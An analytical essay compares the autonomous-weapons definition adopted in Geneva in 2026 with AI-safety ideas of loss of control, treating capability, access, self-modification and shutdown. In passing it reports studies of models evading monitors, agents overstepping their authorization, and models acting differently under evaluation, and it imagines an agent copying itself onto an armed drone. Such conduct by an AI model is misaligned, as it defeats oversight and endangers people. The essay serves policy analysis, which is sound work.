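# Do negotiated definitions of autonomous weapons track the capabilities that create loss of control?

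## What autonomy and loss of control mean in the two debates

Diplomats who negotiate on autonomous weapons and AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, tend to mean different things by "autonomous". The diplomats mostly have in mind something like the gun on many warships that finds an incoming missile by radar, aims and fires without a sailor deciding on the shot. This gun does one job and cannot plan. The researchers mostly have in mind AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human help. An agent can work on a plan for hours but holds no weapon. Both groups also warn about losing control, and they tend to mean different things by that too.

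This matters more because an army can connect an AI agent to a weapon, and it is then unclear which set of rules, if either, covers what could go wrong.

### Autonomy as an arrangement, autonomy as an ability

The weapons talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the CCW's work on what it calls lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group's mandate, reproduced in UN (2025), requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", so a single state can block a text. The treaty's 128 parties also decide by consensus. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the US, Russia and other military powers stopped the parties from opening treaty negotiations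 on 21 November 2026, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The parties instead gave the GGE until 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

Much of the dispute is about international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires an attacker to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. Russia holds that IHL already governs autonomous weapons. Most governments at the conference replied that nobody wrote those rules with automated targeting in mind.

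Most definitions of an autonomous weapon take the form given in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026): a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. This definition is functional, so it covers any weapon that performs these tasks without a human, whatever technology it uses. States spent much of 2025 arguing over which tasks to list. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three verbs, partly to exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could make the definition too narrow. According to a UN transcript, the GGE's chair later told delegates that the group had adopted its final report, with a working definition, on 4 September 2026.

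The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, applies the phrase "without human intervention" only to the execution of the listed tasks. A weapon stays in the class even if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. A weapon can therefore count as autonomous even if people designed it, chose its mission and launched it.

AI safety researchers start from what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes agentic capabilities as the capacity to act autonomously, make and carry out plans, delegate tasks, use many tools and reach long-term goals despite obstacles. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, define autonomy as "sustained goal-directed action without human intervention". The weapons definition also contains the words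 "without human intervention", but the match is misleading because in weapons law they describe people's role in a few tasks, while in AI safety they describe an ability that comes in degrees.

Requiring human approval can change whether a system counts as an autonomous weapon without changing what the system can do. If a navy rewires the missile-defence gun so that a sailor must press a button before each shot, the gun stops being an autonomous weapon, though its radar and barrel are the same. Similarly, if a company makes an employee approve every step an AI agent takes, the agent can still plan just as well. If that agent recommends targets to officers, who then decide, it is a decision-support system and falls outside the functional definition, however good its plans are.

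### Three ways to lose control

In the weapons debate, losing control usually means that a weapon strikes something its operator did not intend, though the weapon may be working as designed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. States disagree about how much control over the use of force the law already requires. Bruun and colleagues report that most states in 2025 endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC read international humanitarian law as already requiring such control, while the US regards it as good guidance but not an existing legal requirement.

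Control can also fail when a person who would intervene has no time to. This is the one sense of losing control that both debates plainly share. Navies automate missile defence because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the expert review's point that AI agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

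The fear specific to AI safety is of a larger loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report distinguishes an active form, in which systems undermine control, from a passive one, in which people gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions. Experts disagree sharply about the risk. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour first. From here on, unqualified "loss of control" means that a system is beyond anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain.

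Other writers use "loss of control" more loosely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies it whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, so an erratic system with no goals would qualify. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three levels. A "deviation" does some harm and is easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent. It also describes a search for a definition in defence, aviation and nuclear safety, which found none that settled the matter for AI. A weapon that hits a crowded market and then runs out of ammunition does the kind of harm that weapons law exists to prevent, but it falls far short of a strict loss of control because the event does not persist.

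### What is lost

Most of these definitions don't explain control itself, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. An "entity" (a person, a company, a navy) sets the goal, and a "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach it.

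They express this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which is "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of *g* if the function is "yes" for at least one system available to it. An entity can therefore control one goal but not another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first. For example, a navy can be in control of protecting its ship but have no control over which object the gun shoots at next.

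Four things have to hold, on this account, for an entity to be in control:

- It can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
- Its system runs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- The system has enough capacity for whatever the environment throws at it. Chin and colleagues take this from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. Their military example is a missile defence that can stop any one missile and fails against a thousand at once.
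- The goals of the system's parts fit the goals of the whole.

Each of these failures is a different way of losing control. In 2018 an Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it killed her, but never classified her as a pedestrian. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier fails at much the same point, between sensing and deciding. A person who cannot intervene in time lacks capacity, in this case speed. Mismatched goals are closest to what AI safety researchers fear. Chin and colleagues imagine a truck driver who steals the cargo. The driver is fully in control, but the company has lost control of its delivery. They count an AI system as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, so an AI agent could take the driver's place in this example. They also argue that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it.

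The account is very broad, which is a drawback. Even a broken thermostat counts as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues also deliberately leave "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, so two analysts can look at the same accident and disagree about whether anyone lost control. The definition doesn't distinguish losses that people cannot undo, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does. The account is most useful for asking who lost control, and over which goal, when someone claims that control was lost.

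### Capability, propensity and access

A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Access is what people have connected the system to and allowed it to do, such as use the internet, run code, move money or fire a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as requiring all three: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that offers the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with a cloud-computing account may run on the same model, but only the agent has access to servers it might copy itself to.

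The tendency to undermine control can come from someone's instructions, but researchers more often worry about misalignment, in which training leaves a system with goals that its developers did not intend. The tendency need not involve malice or anything like a human motive. The report gives an example from a game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still play the game well, but it had learned the wrong goal.

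Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that capability alone is not enough. They scored 13 models on three factors: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They multiplied the scores, so a model that scores zero on any factor scores zero overall. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases in which a model pursues a harmful objective while a monitor watches. The combined score correlated strongly with the models' failure rates (0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score and the failure rate partly measured the same things. Each scenario combined an aspect of all three factors, and a case counted as a failure only if the model both reached the harmful objective and evaded the monitor. A comparison between two models is better evidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models,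 had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely and Gemini 3 Pro more often. The factors are also not independent, since capability and misaligned motive rose together when the team switched on step-by-step reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen models.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) provides evidence about access, though it uses "loss of control" in a much weaker sense, for agents that overstep their authorization during a task. The rate of overstepping rose from 0% to 55% when the constraints on the agent were loosened and an unsafe action was also available. Pressure to reach the goal added only a little. In a follow-up, the researchers kept both conditions and gave agents legitimate, solvable tasks in ten new settings, with no attacker and no malicious instruction. The agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs. Some models overstepped much more often than others under the same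 conditions, which suggests a difference in propensity. None of these agents escaped anyone's control, but the results suggest that what an agent can access and how firmly it is constrained can matter as much as how capable it is.

The gun and the agent differ in both access and capability. The gun has access to lethal force by design, but it has no capability that would let it evade human control for long. The agent may have worrying capabilities, and its access depends on the next person to deploy it. A functional definition of autonomous weapons mostly concerns access, since it depends on whether a machine may use force without human intervention. AI developers' capability thresholds mostly concern capability, since they are the levels of measured ability at which developers require extra safeguards.

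### Two kinds of situational awareness

Soldiers use "situational awareness" to mean knowledge of their surroundings, including where enemy and friendly forces are and what is about to happen. Chin and colleagues describe two ways it can fail, using the researcher Mica Endsley's 1995 distinction between failing to perceive a situation and failing to comprehend it. A driver without glasses who doesn't see a child running into the road has failed to perceive the situation. If a political party plans its campaign on months-old polls, it has the numbers but fails to comprehend what they now mean.

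The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines situational awareness, in the AI safety sense, as an AI system's ability to access and use information about itself, the processes that can modify it, or the context of its deployment, including whether someone is testing it. Commanders want as much military situational awareness as they can get, but evaluators worry about the AI safety kind because a model that recognizes a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards. Huang and colleagues therefore classify it under monitoring evasion rather than capability.

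A machine can have either kind of situational awareness without the other. The missile-defence gun's radar picture gives it a narrow form of the military kind, but the gun has no usable information about itself. A language model can detect that it is being evaluated without having any information about events on a battlefield. So a procurement officer who asks for "better situational awareness" and an evaluator who reports it may mean unrelated properties of the same product.

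### When a definition tracks a capability

A definition tracks a capability if gaining that capability changes whether a system is covered or which duties apply to it. One can test this by adding one ability to a system, holding its connections and permissions fixed, and checking whether the system's legal status or its developer's obligations change.

If the makers of a remotely operated gun add software that can pick out targets and fire at them unaided, the gun becomes an autonomous weapon under the functional definition, so the definition tracks that ability. An AI agent with no weapon stays outside the definition even if it becomes able to set up working copies of itself on other computers, which researchers call self-replication. Giving the agent a weapon and permission to choose the targets would bring it under the definition, but that is a change of access. Holding access fixed separates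 such changes from changes in capability.

The duties an instrument imposes matter as well as which systems it covers. Even if the definition doesn't mention an ability, a rule elsewhere in the instrument may depend on it, so that a system that gains the ability faces a new obligation. But the rule applies only to systems that meet the definition. The ICRC (2026) made this point in August about the GGE's draft report, calling the definition "the foundation for all subsequent provisions" and urging states not to weaken or narrow it.

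States wrote the functional definition to decide which weapons need special rules under IHL. A weapon can kill the wrong people without being able to plan, copy itself or recognize when it is being tested, so a definition that ignores those abilities may still serve that purpose well. The omission becomes a problem if states rely on the definition to deal with loss of control in the AI safety sense.

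## The definition agreed in Geneva in September 2026

The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a preparatory meeting the following week and counted 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes his presentation. Paragraph 25, the 2026 characterization, describes the weapons that the rest of the report covers. The chair called it a "working characterization", while several delegations, including Australia and Russia, called it a working definition. Pakistan argued that the paragraph prohibits nothing and imposes no duties by itself, so its wording didn't need to be watertight. Delegations still argued over single words, because the paragraphs that follow don't apply to a weapon that paragraph 25 leaves out.

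### What paragraph 25 covers

Aurel Sari, a professor of public international law at Exeter, quotes the adopted opening sentence in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. A lethal autonomous weapon system has to meet four conditions:

- It is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The components can sit in one machine or in several. An AI system with no weapon in the combination doesn't qualify.
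- It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". It needs all three abilities. Identification had once been an alternative in this list, and Norway called the change a big concession.
- It can engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It can do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 had tied these words to the execution of the three tasks, but the adopted sentence doesn't.

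Three subparagraphs qualify the sentence. Under (a), a weapon still counts if people only program in a set of potential targets or their characteristics beforehand, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Under (b), a weapon that can kill still counts when someone uses it in a way that kills nobody. Subparagraph (c) leaves states free to revise the characterization later.

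Shortly before the adoption, the chair read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, only Türkiye then asked to speak, and it didn't dispute his reading. His statement isn't part of the paragraph, though, so a state that dislikes it could later argue that it agreed only to the paragraph itself.

### Capable of, or designed to

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of transcripts produced by speech-recognition software, records the week's arguments. On Monday 31 August, delegates began with a draft about components that "can" identify, select and engage a target. India and Israel wanted "designed to" instead. Israel argued that weapons law usually defines a weapon by its design, because design reflects what the weapon is for. Switzerland objected that this would shift attention from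 what a system can do to what its makers say it is for. Norway added that intent is hard to prove, and that most weapons are built to produce some physical effect rather than specifically to kill people.

That afternoon the chair proposed dropping "can", so that the components "operate together to" perform the three tasks. Ireland objected that the new wording could refer to design and intent, and the United Kingdom asked for "can" back. China, by contrast, wanted to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It argued that a device for lighting up or marking a battlefield might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances, but didn't belong in the class. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair replied that the 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War began as an anti-aircraft weapon and turned out to be a superb anti-tank weapon.

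The group adopted the words "capable of". The chair added in his recorded understanding that it does not matter what a system was designed for or what its primary function is, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals in those terms.

So paragraph 25 contains a capability test, and it looks more like an AI developer's capability threshold than section titles in a weapons treaty usually do. But it tests for only three abilities and doesn't measure how advanced each one is. A gun that can tell a missile from a seagull meets the test, and so does a drone that can plan a week-long campaign, provided each can find a target and kill without help.

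### Loss of life

Russia wanted the opening sentence to mention "causing death to a person". It argued that without those words the paragraph would also cover attacks that only damage infrastructure, which it considered outside the group's mandate on *lethal* weapons. The chair's compromise was "with lethal force", and he told Panama that he needed the phrase to get consensus.

Panama asked what the term meant, and whether an autonomous weapon would fall outside the text if it attacked a civilian who lost a limb but survived. Austria pointed out that IHL doesn't commonly use the term. The chair replied that criminal law does, and that (b) protected the position of states like Panama.

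Belgium raised a different concern the next morning, according to the United Nations transcript. It said "with lethal force" might exclude weapons that have no inherent lethal or kinetic capability, such as cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. It preferred to delete the phrase but could accept a Swiss proposal to write only "with force".

The question was still open on 3 September, when the chair circulated a revised report and, according to the United Nations transcript, asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone because he was still thinking about it. The phrase eventually adopted, "in a way that results in loss of life", is odd because he had objected on Monday to describing a result. Nobody knows whether a weapon will kill until it has been used, so the phrase, read on its own, could mean that a weapon meets the definition only after it has killed someone. This is presumably why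 the chair stated for the record that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. On his reading, the weapon only needs to be able to kill.

Belgium's worry still applies under the new wording. The definition excludes cyber weapons that cannot kill anyone. It might cover one that could, for example by disabling a hospital's ventilators, but only if states accept that the code is a weapon and that the ventilators are a target it "engages".

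### Who picked the target, and when

Many missiles steer themselves to a target that a person has chosen, and most states didn't want to call them autonomous weapons. The exclusion in (a) keeps them out of the definition. The ICRC feared that someone could read the exclusion's phrase "group of targets" to mean a whole category, such as "tanks in general". Pakistan made the argument most sharply, saying that soldiers in practice pick out groups of targets by their characteristics. If such a group qualifies for the exclusion, it argued, then the exclusion cancels the rule that programming in characteristics makes no difference, and paragraph 25 covers very little.

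Norway gave the clearest examples of what it thought the exclusion meant. An enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out each tank. But three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, and neither is the whole class of enemy vehicles.

The chair's recorded understanding is close to Norway's. Under it, a specific group is one that the people involved in the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon meets the definition. This answers Pakistan's objection about as well as a statement outside the text can.

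Brazil raised a further problem, about time. A fire-and-forget missile reaches its target soon after launch, so the operator has a fair idea of what it will find there. A loitering munition, which circles until it attacks, might search for its one target for hours or even days while the surroundings change. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also chose "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The chair tried "and the moment of engagement", which almost nobody liked:

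- The United Kingdom and Singapore said that users of existing weapons, including mines, missiles and torpedoes, can't fix the exact moment in advance.
- China warned that the condition would pull many non-autonomous weapons into the class.
- Israel thought the only question that mattered was who determined the target.
- Belgium and Nigeria feared that the words would let more autonomous weapons out.

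Belgium and Nigeria seem to have had the effect backwards, since an extra condition makes an exclusion harder to meet. The United Kingdom proposed the wording "circumstances of engagement", and the United States proposed "timing of attack". Singapore suggested that people need only take the anticipated circumstances into account, but Brazil rejected that as too weak.

On the last evening, the chair explained the exclusion in terms of who determines the target and didn't mention time. If that is the only test, Brazil's loitering munition is outside paragraph 25 no matter how long it waits.

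### Where the weapon ends

Sari's blog post is mostly about the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, a term the United States and Israel disliked. The chair said the replacement meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. For example, a weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. "Operating together" suggests a looser connection.

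This matters most for networks. One sensor may spot a possible target, software may analyse the data, and a weapon somewhere else may fire. Which component does which job can change with the circumstances, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. The word "capable" broadens the definition further. On a literal reading, a sensor might count as a component because it could contribute to an attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires the treaty's parties to check whether new weapons are lawful, so they might then have to review the sensor. Sari says it is unclear whether the GGE intended this.

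The group probably didn't intend the definition to cover decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon. Australia told the group that it didn't understand the text as aiming to capture them. But Russia wanted to be sure that a weapon still meets the definition when its targeting and command elements are in separate units. A definition that includes a separate targeting unit but excludes a decision-support system is hard to write, because the two may run the same software. If an AI agent with no weapon of its own falls under paragraph 25, it will most likely be as a component of a weapon split up in this way.

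### Who does the selecting

The verb "select" is also a problem. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper on the June draft, Sari (2026) argues that selecting a target is a process rather than a single act. In NATO doctrine, staff narrow a pool of candidates by applying successive sets of criteria, until they approve some for attack. Software now does part of this work. An autonomous weapon does only a little of it, near the end, when it matches what its sensors detect against a profile supplied by people.

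This leaves two ways to read the definition. If "selecting" includes choosing a category of target, no weapon selects without human intervention, so none meets the definition. If it means only finding an instance of the category, many weapons do it, including some from the 1980s. Subparagraph (a) effectively adopts the narrower meaning, because a weapon can still meet the definition when people set the characteristics of its target. Sari thinks states should worry less about how to connect the verbs and more about how the operator and the system divide the work.

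The division of labour also has legal consequences. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when they switch the weapon on. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* illustrates the problem with someone who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets but not whether the object on the sensor is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van. The ICRC, by Sari's account, suggests that the operator has to finish verifying before launch. If Sari is right, a drone that hunts for tanks carries out part of a legal check after launch, when no person is controlling it.

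His account also suggests a gap in paragraph 25, though he doesn't dwell on it. The paragraph focuses on the drone that matches a profile at the end of the process, but an AI system that discards nine-tenths of the candidates at an early stage may have more influence over who dies.

### Five systems

We can test what paragraph 25 tracks by taking five systems and adding one ability at a time to each while keeping its access fixed. The classifications below follow the adopted sentence and the chair's understandings, but a government could dispute some of these classifications.

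| System | Inside paragraph 25? | Add planning | Add self-replication | Add situational awareness (AI safety sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Yes | No change | No change | No change |
| Drone sent at one named vehicle | No | Changes only if it can now choose other targets | No change | No change |
| Drone told to find tanks in an area | Yes | No change | No change | No change |
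| AI agent that plans strikes for human approval | No, unless it counts as a component of an autonomous weapon | No change | No change | No change |
| Self-copying cyber agent | No, unless it counts as a weapon that can kill | No change | Already has it | No change |

The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether the target is destroyed, with no operator input during the engagement. It mostly defends ships against missiles, but it can also shoot at crewed aircraft, and so can kill. Czechia asked the group not to automatically include defensive systems like this. Norway didn't mind including them, since they raise no particular concerns about human control.

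The gun also shows that the paragraph combines a test of what a weapon can do with a test of how people use it, and it isn't obvious which should take precedence. If the crew switches the gun to a mode in which a sailor approves every shot, it is still capable of firing without the sailor, so on the chair's reading it presumably stays in the class unless someone removes the automatic mode altogether. But the exclusion in (a) depends on what people do in a particular attack, so if the sailor picks out one specific missile, the gun seems to drop out of the class for that shot.

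In Norway's licence-plate case, a drone is sent to attack one vehicle. The drone might plan a cleverer route, or wait under a bridge until the vehicle comes past, and still fall outside the definition. But suppose it works out that it should first destroy an air-defence radar on the way, and does so. It has then identified, selected and engaged a target that no person chose, which puts it inside the definition. Its orders don't permit this, but the chair's test is what a system can do, so the classification depends on whether anything prevents the drone from attacking the radar. Even here, planning matters under paragraph 25 only when it gives the system the ability to choose targets.

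A drone that looks for tanks already falls within the definition. Pakistan called a munition of this kind, sent against a category of objects over a wide area, the "paradigm case". Paragraph 25 has no higher tier, so a version that can plan for days and copy its software to other drones gets the same classification as one that can do neither. Some of the duties in paragraphs 31 to 39 may still be relevant to those added capabilities.

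A person approves each strike that the agent plans, so the agent is a decision-support system. The classification doesn't depend on how long the person looks at the plan, or on whether they could have come up with a better one. Self-replication matters here because an agent can use it to change its own access. If the agent copies itself onto the computer that controls an armed drone, it acquires a weapon, and the combination may then meet all four conditions. An analysis that holds access fixed misses this possibility. But paragraph 25 would start to apply only once the agent had reached the drone, and by then its operators might already have lost control of the agent.

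**The cyber agent** comes closest to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control, since it can spread to computers that its makers don't run. Whether paragraph 25 covers it depends on how Belgium's question about cyber weapons is answered, not on its ability to copy itself.

Situational awareness doesn't change any of the classifications in principle, but it could make them harder to get right. They depend on evidence about what a system is capable of, and a model that recognizes an evaluation might hold back an ability that it would use in the field. Officials could then classify it wrongly. INHR, an organization that runs expert dialogues on military AI, raised a related concern on 31 August. It told delegates that AI agents may behave differently when they recognize that they are being evaluated, and it asked for testing under realistic conditions, but it didn't propose any change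 to paragraph 25.

### After the Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the treaty's parties endorse its text at their Review Conference in November and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Some states wanted to turn the text into a treaty straight away. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states had declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. Austria complained in September 2026 that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted negotiations to start from the remaining text. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and Türkiye said that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

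*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a compromise in October. States would negotiate for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and finish a draft protocol by the end of that period. A group of seven countries had asked for 25 days and a draft in 2027.

The conference kept the 2028 date but did not agree to start negotiations. It left the GGE to recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the group keeps its consensus rule, any state can block that recommendation. For now, paragraph 25 is not binding, and states can still rewrite it under (c).

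## Self-modification and shutdown: left out of the definition, kept as duties

The definition in paragraph 25 applies regardless of whether a weapon can modify itself or whether anyone can switch it off. AI safety researchers would ask about both early on, and some states once wanted both in the definition. The GGE dealt with both issues in later paragraphs, as duties on states that use autonomous weapons.

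### China's five characteristics

China proposed the best-known definition of this kind in April 2018. According to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, it required a lethal autonomous weapon to have five features:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
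- Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

A weapon that nobody can stop and that keeps gaining unexpected abilities is close to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control, but the functional definition mentions nothing like this.

China (2022) later used the same list more narrowly, to separate unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones. It said weapons with all five features have "anti-human characteristics". It suggested that states consider the example of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, a 1995 addition to the CCW that banned those lasers before they reached the battlefield. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, as long as people always controlled them and could suspend them at any time.

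France defined these weapons just as narrowly. In a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks, France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems with no human supervision and no link of any kind to the chain of command. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee explicitly included self-modification, defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, and go beyond the framework people set for its use.

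By 2023 there were enough competing definitions for the GGE's chair to issue a compilation of them.

### Nobody wants a weapon they can't switch off

No army would buy the weapon that China's definition describes. A commander gains nothing from a munition that nobody can recall and that kills regardless of target, since the targets might include the commander's own troops. IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. Because a weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, a manufacturer could escape the ban by adding an off switch, even if the weapon kept learning in ways nobody expected. France's definition has a similar loophole, because a single working radio link to headquarters excludes a weapon.

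Lawfare, a website on law and national security, criticized China's 2018 definition as very narrow, with many exclusions. It noted that the Chinese delegation called for a ban only a few days after publishing the definition. A ban on those terms would have required China to give up very little.

These definitions do name adaptive behaviour, which the GGE's definition omits, but a definition can name an ability without tracking it. Suppose a manufacturer gives an ordinary attack drone the ability to learn in the field. Under China's definition, this changes the drone's status only if it was already uncontrolled, unstoppable and indiscriminate, so in practice its status never changes.

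If a weapon needed only one of the five features instead of all of them, the definition would cover most of the world's artillery, because nobody can recall a fired shell. Duties avoid this problem because the definition can stay fairly broad while separate rules deal with learning and shutdown. But states can weaken each duty separately, as they did in 2026.

### From December to September

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contained a prohibition on using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It also contained a list of measures by which states should ensure human judgement and control. Four of them matter most here:

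- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Users can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- People can deactivate it in time, and/or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself.

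The list was still largely intact when the GGE met for its final week. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Human Rights Watch praised the draft for including all four. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text by the end of the week. Among the losses, it lists references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to ethical considerations, and to design and development. It doesn't list mission parameters or deactivation, which suggests that both measures survived in some form.

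| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit | States may not use the weapon | Same prohibition, in paragraph 32 |
| Changes by the system to its mission parameters | States "should" prevent significant ones | Kept, in paragraph 36(d) |
| Deactivation | States "should" ensure it | Apparently kept |
| Legal review of weapons | States "should" carry it out | States "must" carry it out, under paragraph 37 |
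| Predictability and reliability | Absent | Required by paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, but gone from the adopted report |
| Making or stockpiling weapons that can't comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Dropped from the revised draft of 3 September |

### Must and should

Delegations spent part of the last week arguing about whether the measures were obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC said that states could not treat the measures as optional. It considered them a bare minimum already, because they set no precise limit on area or time and reflected how armed forces use existing weapons. Canada did not regard the measures as existing obligations or as cumulative, so a state could presumably choose those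 that suited the circumstances.

Türkiye's statement shortly before the adoption is the best evidence of the final wording. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye named paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 as examples of paragraphs that use "must". It didn't name paragraph 36, which covers mission parameters and deactivation. Türkiye said its list wasn't complete, so the omission isn't proof, but those measures are probably still recommendations. The wording on legal review became stronger, changing from "should" in December to "must".

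The "must" in paragraph 37 may not make it much stronger. Türkiye understood each "must" to reflect existing obligations, and to apply to a state only as far as that state's own obligations go. It pointed out that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires states to review new weapons. On this reading, paragraph 37 may not oblige Türkiye to do anything new.

The group also changed who or what has to be in control. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control", which the chair changed to "control and human judgment". The United States had consistently opposed the old phrase as a fixed formula, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a human must keep controlling the system while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part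 of the controls a weapon may need. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

One practical argument for the new order is that a geofence, which stops a drone at the edge of a permitted area, is a form of control and works faster than any operator. But the new phrase makes it easier to argue that software can provide the control as long as a person exercised judgment earlier. Software control is a weaker safeguard for a system that might get around its own software limits.

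Like paragraph 25, none of these duties binds anyone yet, and states can still revise all of them.

### A weapon that replans

Suppose the drone that hunts for tanks can revise its plan during a mission. How far the measure on mission parameters restricts this depends on what counts as a parameter, which the December draft left undefined. If the parameters are the target type, area and time limit, the drone can choose a new route, wait for a better moment or attack the tanks in a different order without changing any of them. But if the route is also a parameter, a drone that flies around a storm may have broken the rule.

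Türkiye took the permissive view, stating for the record that paragraph 36(d) doesn't rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorized beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is one state's interpretation, but a reasonable one, since a drone that needed human permission to avoid each obstacle would be of little use.

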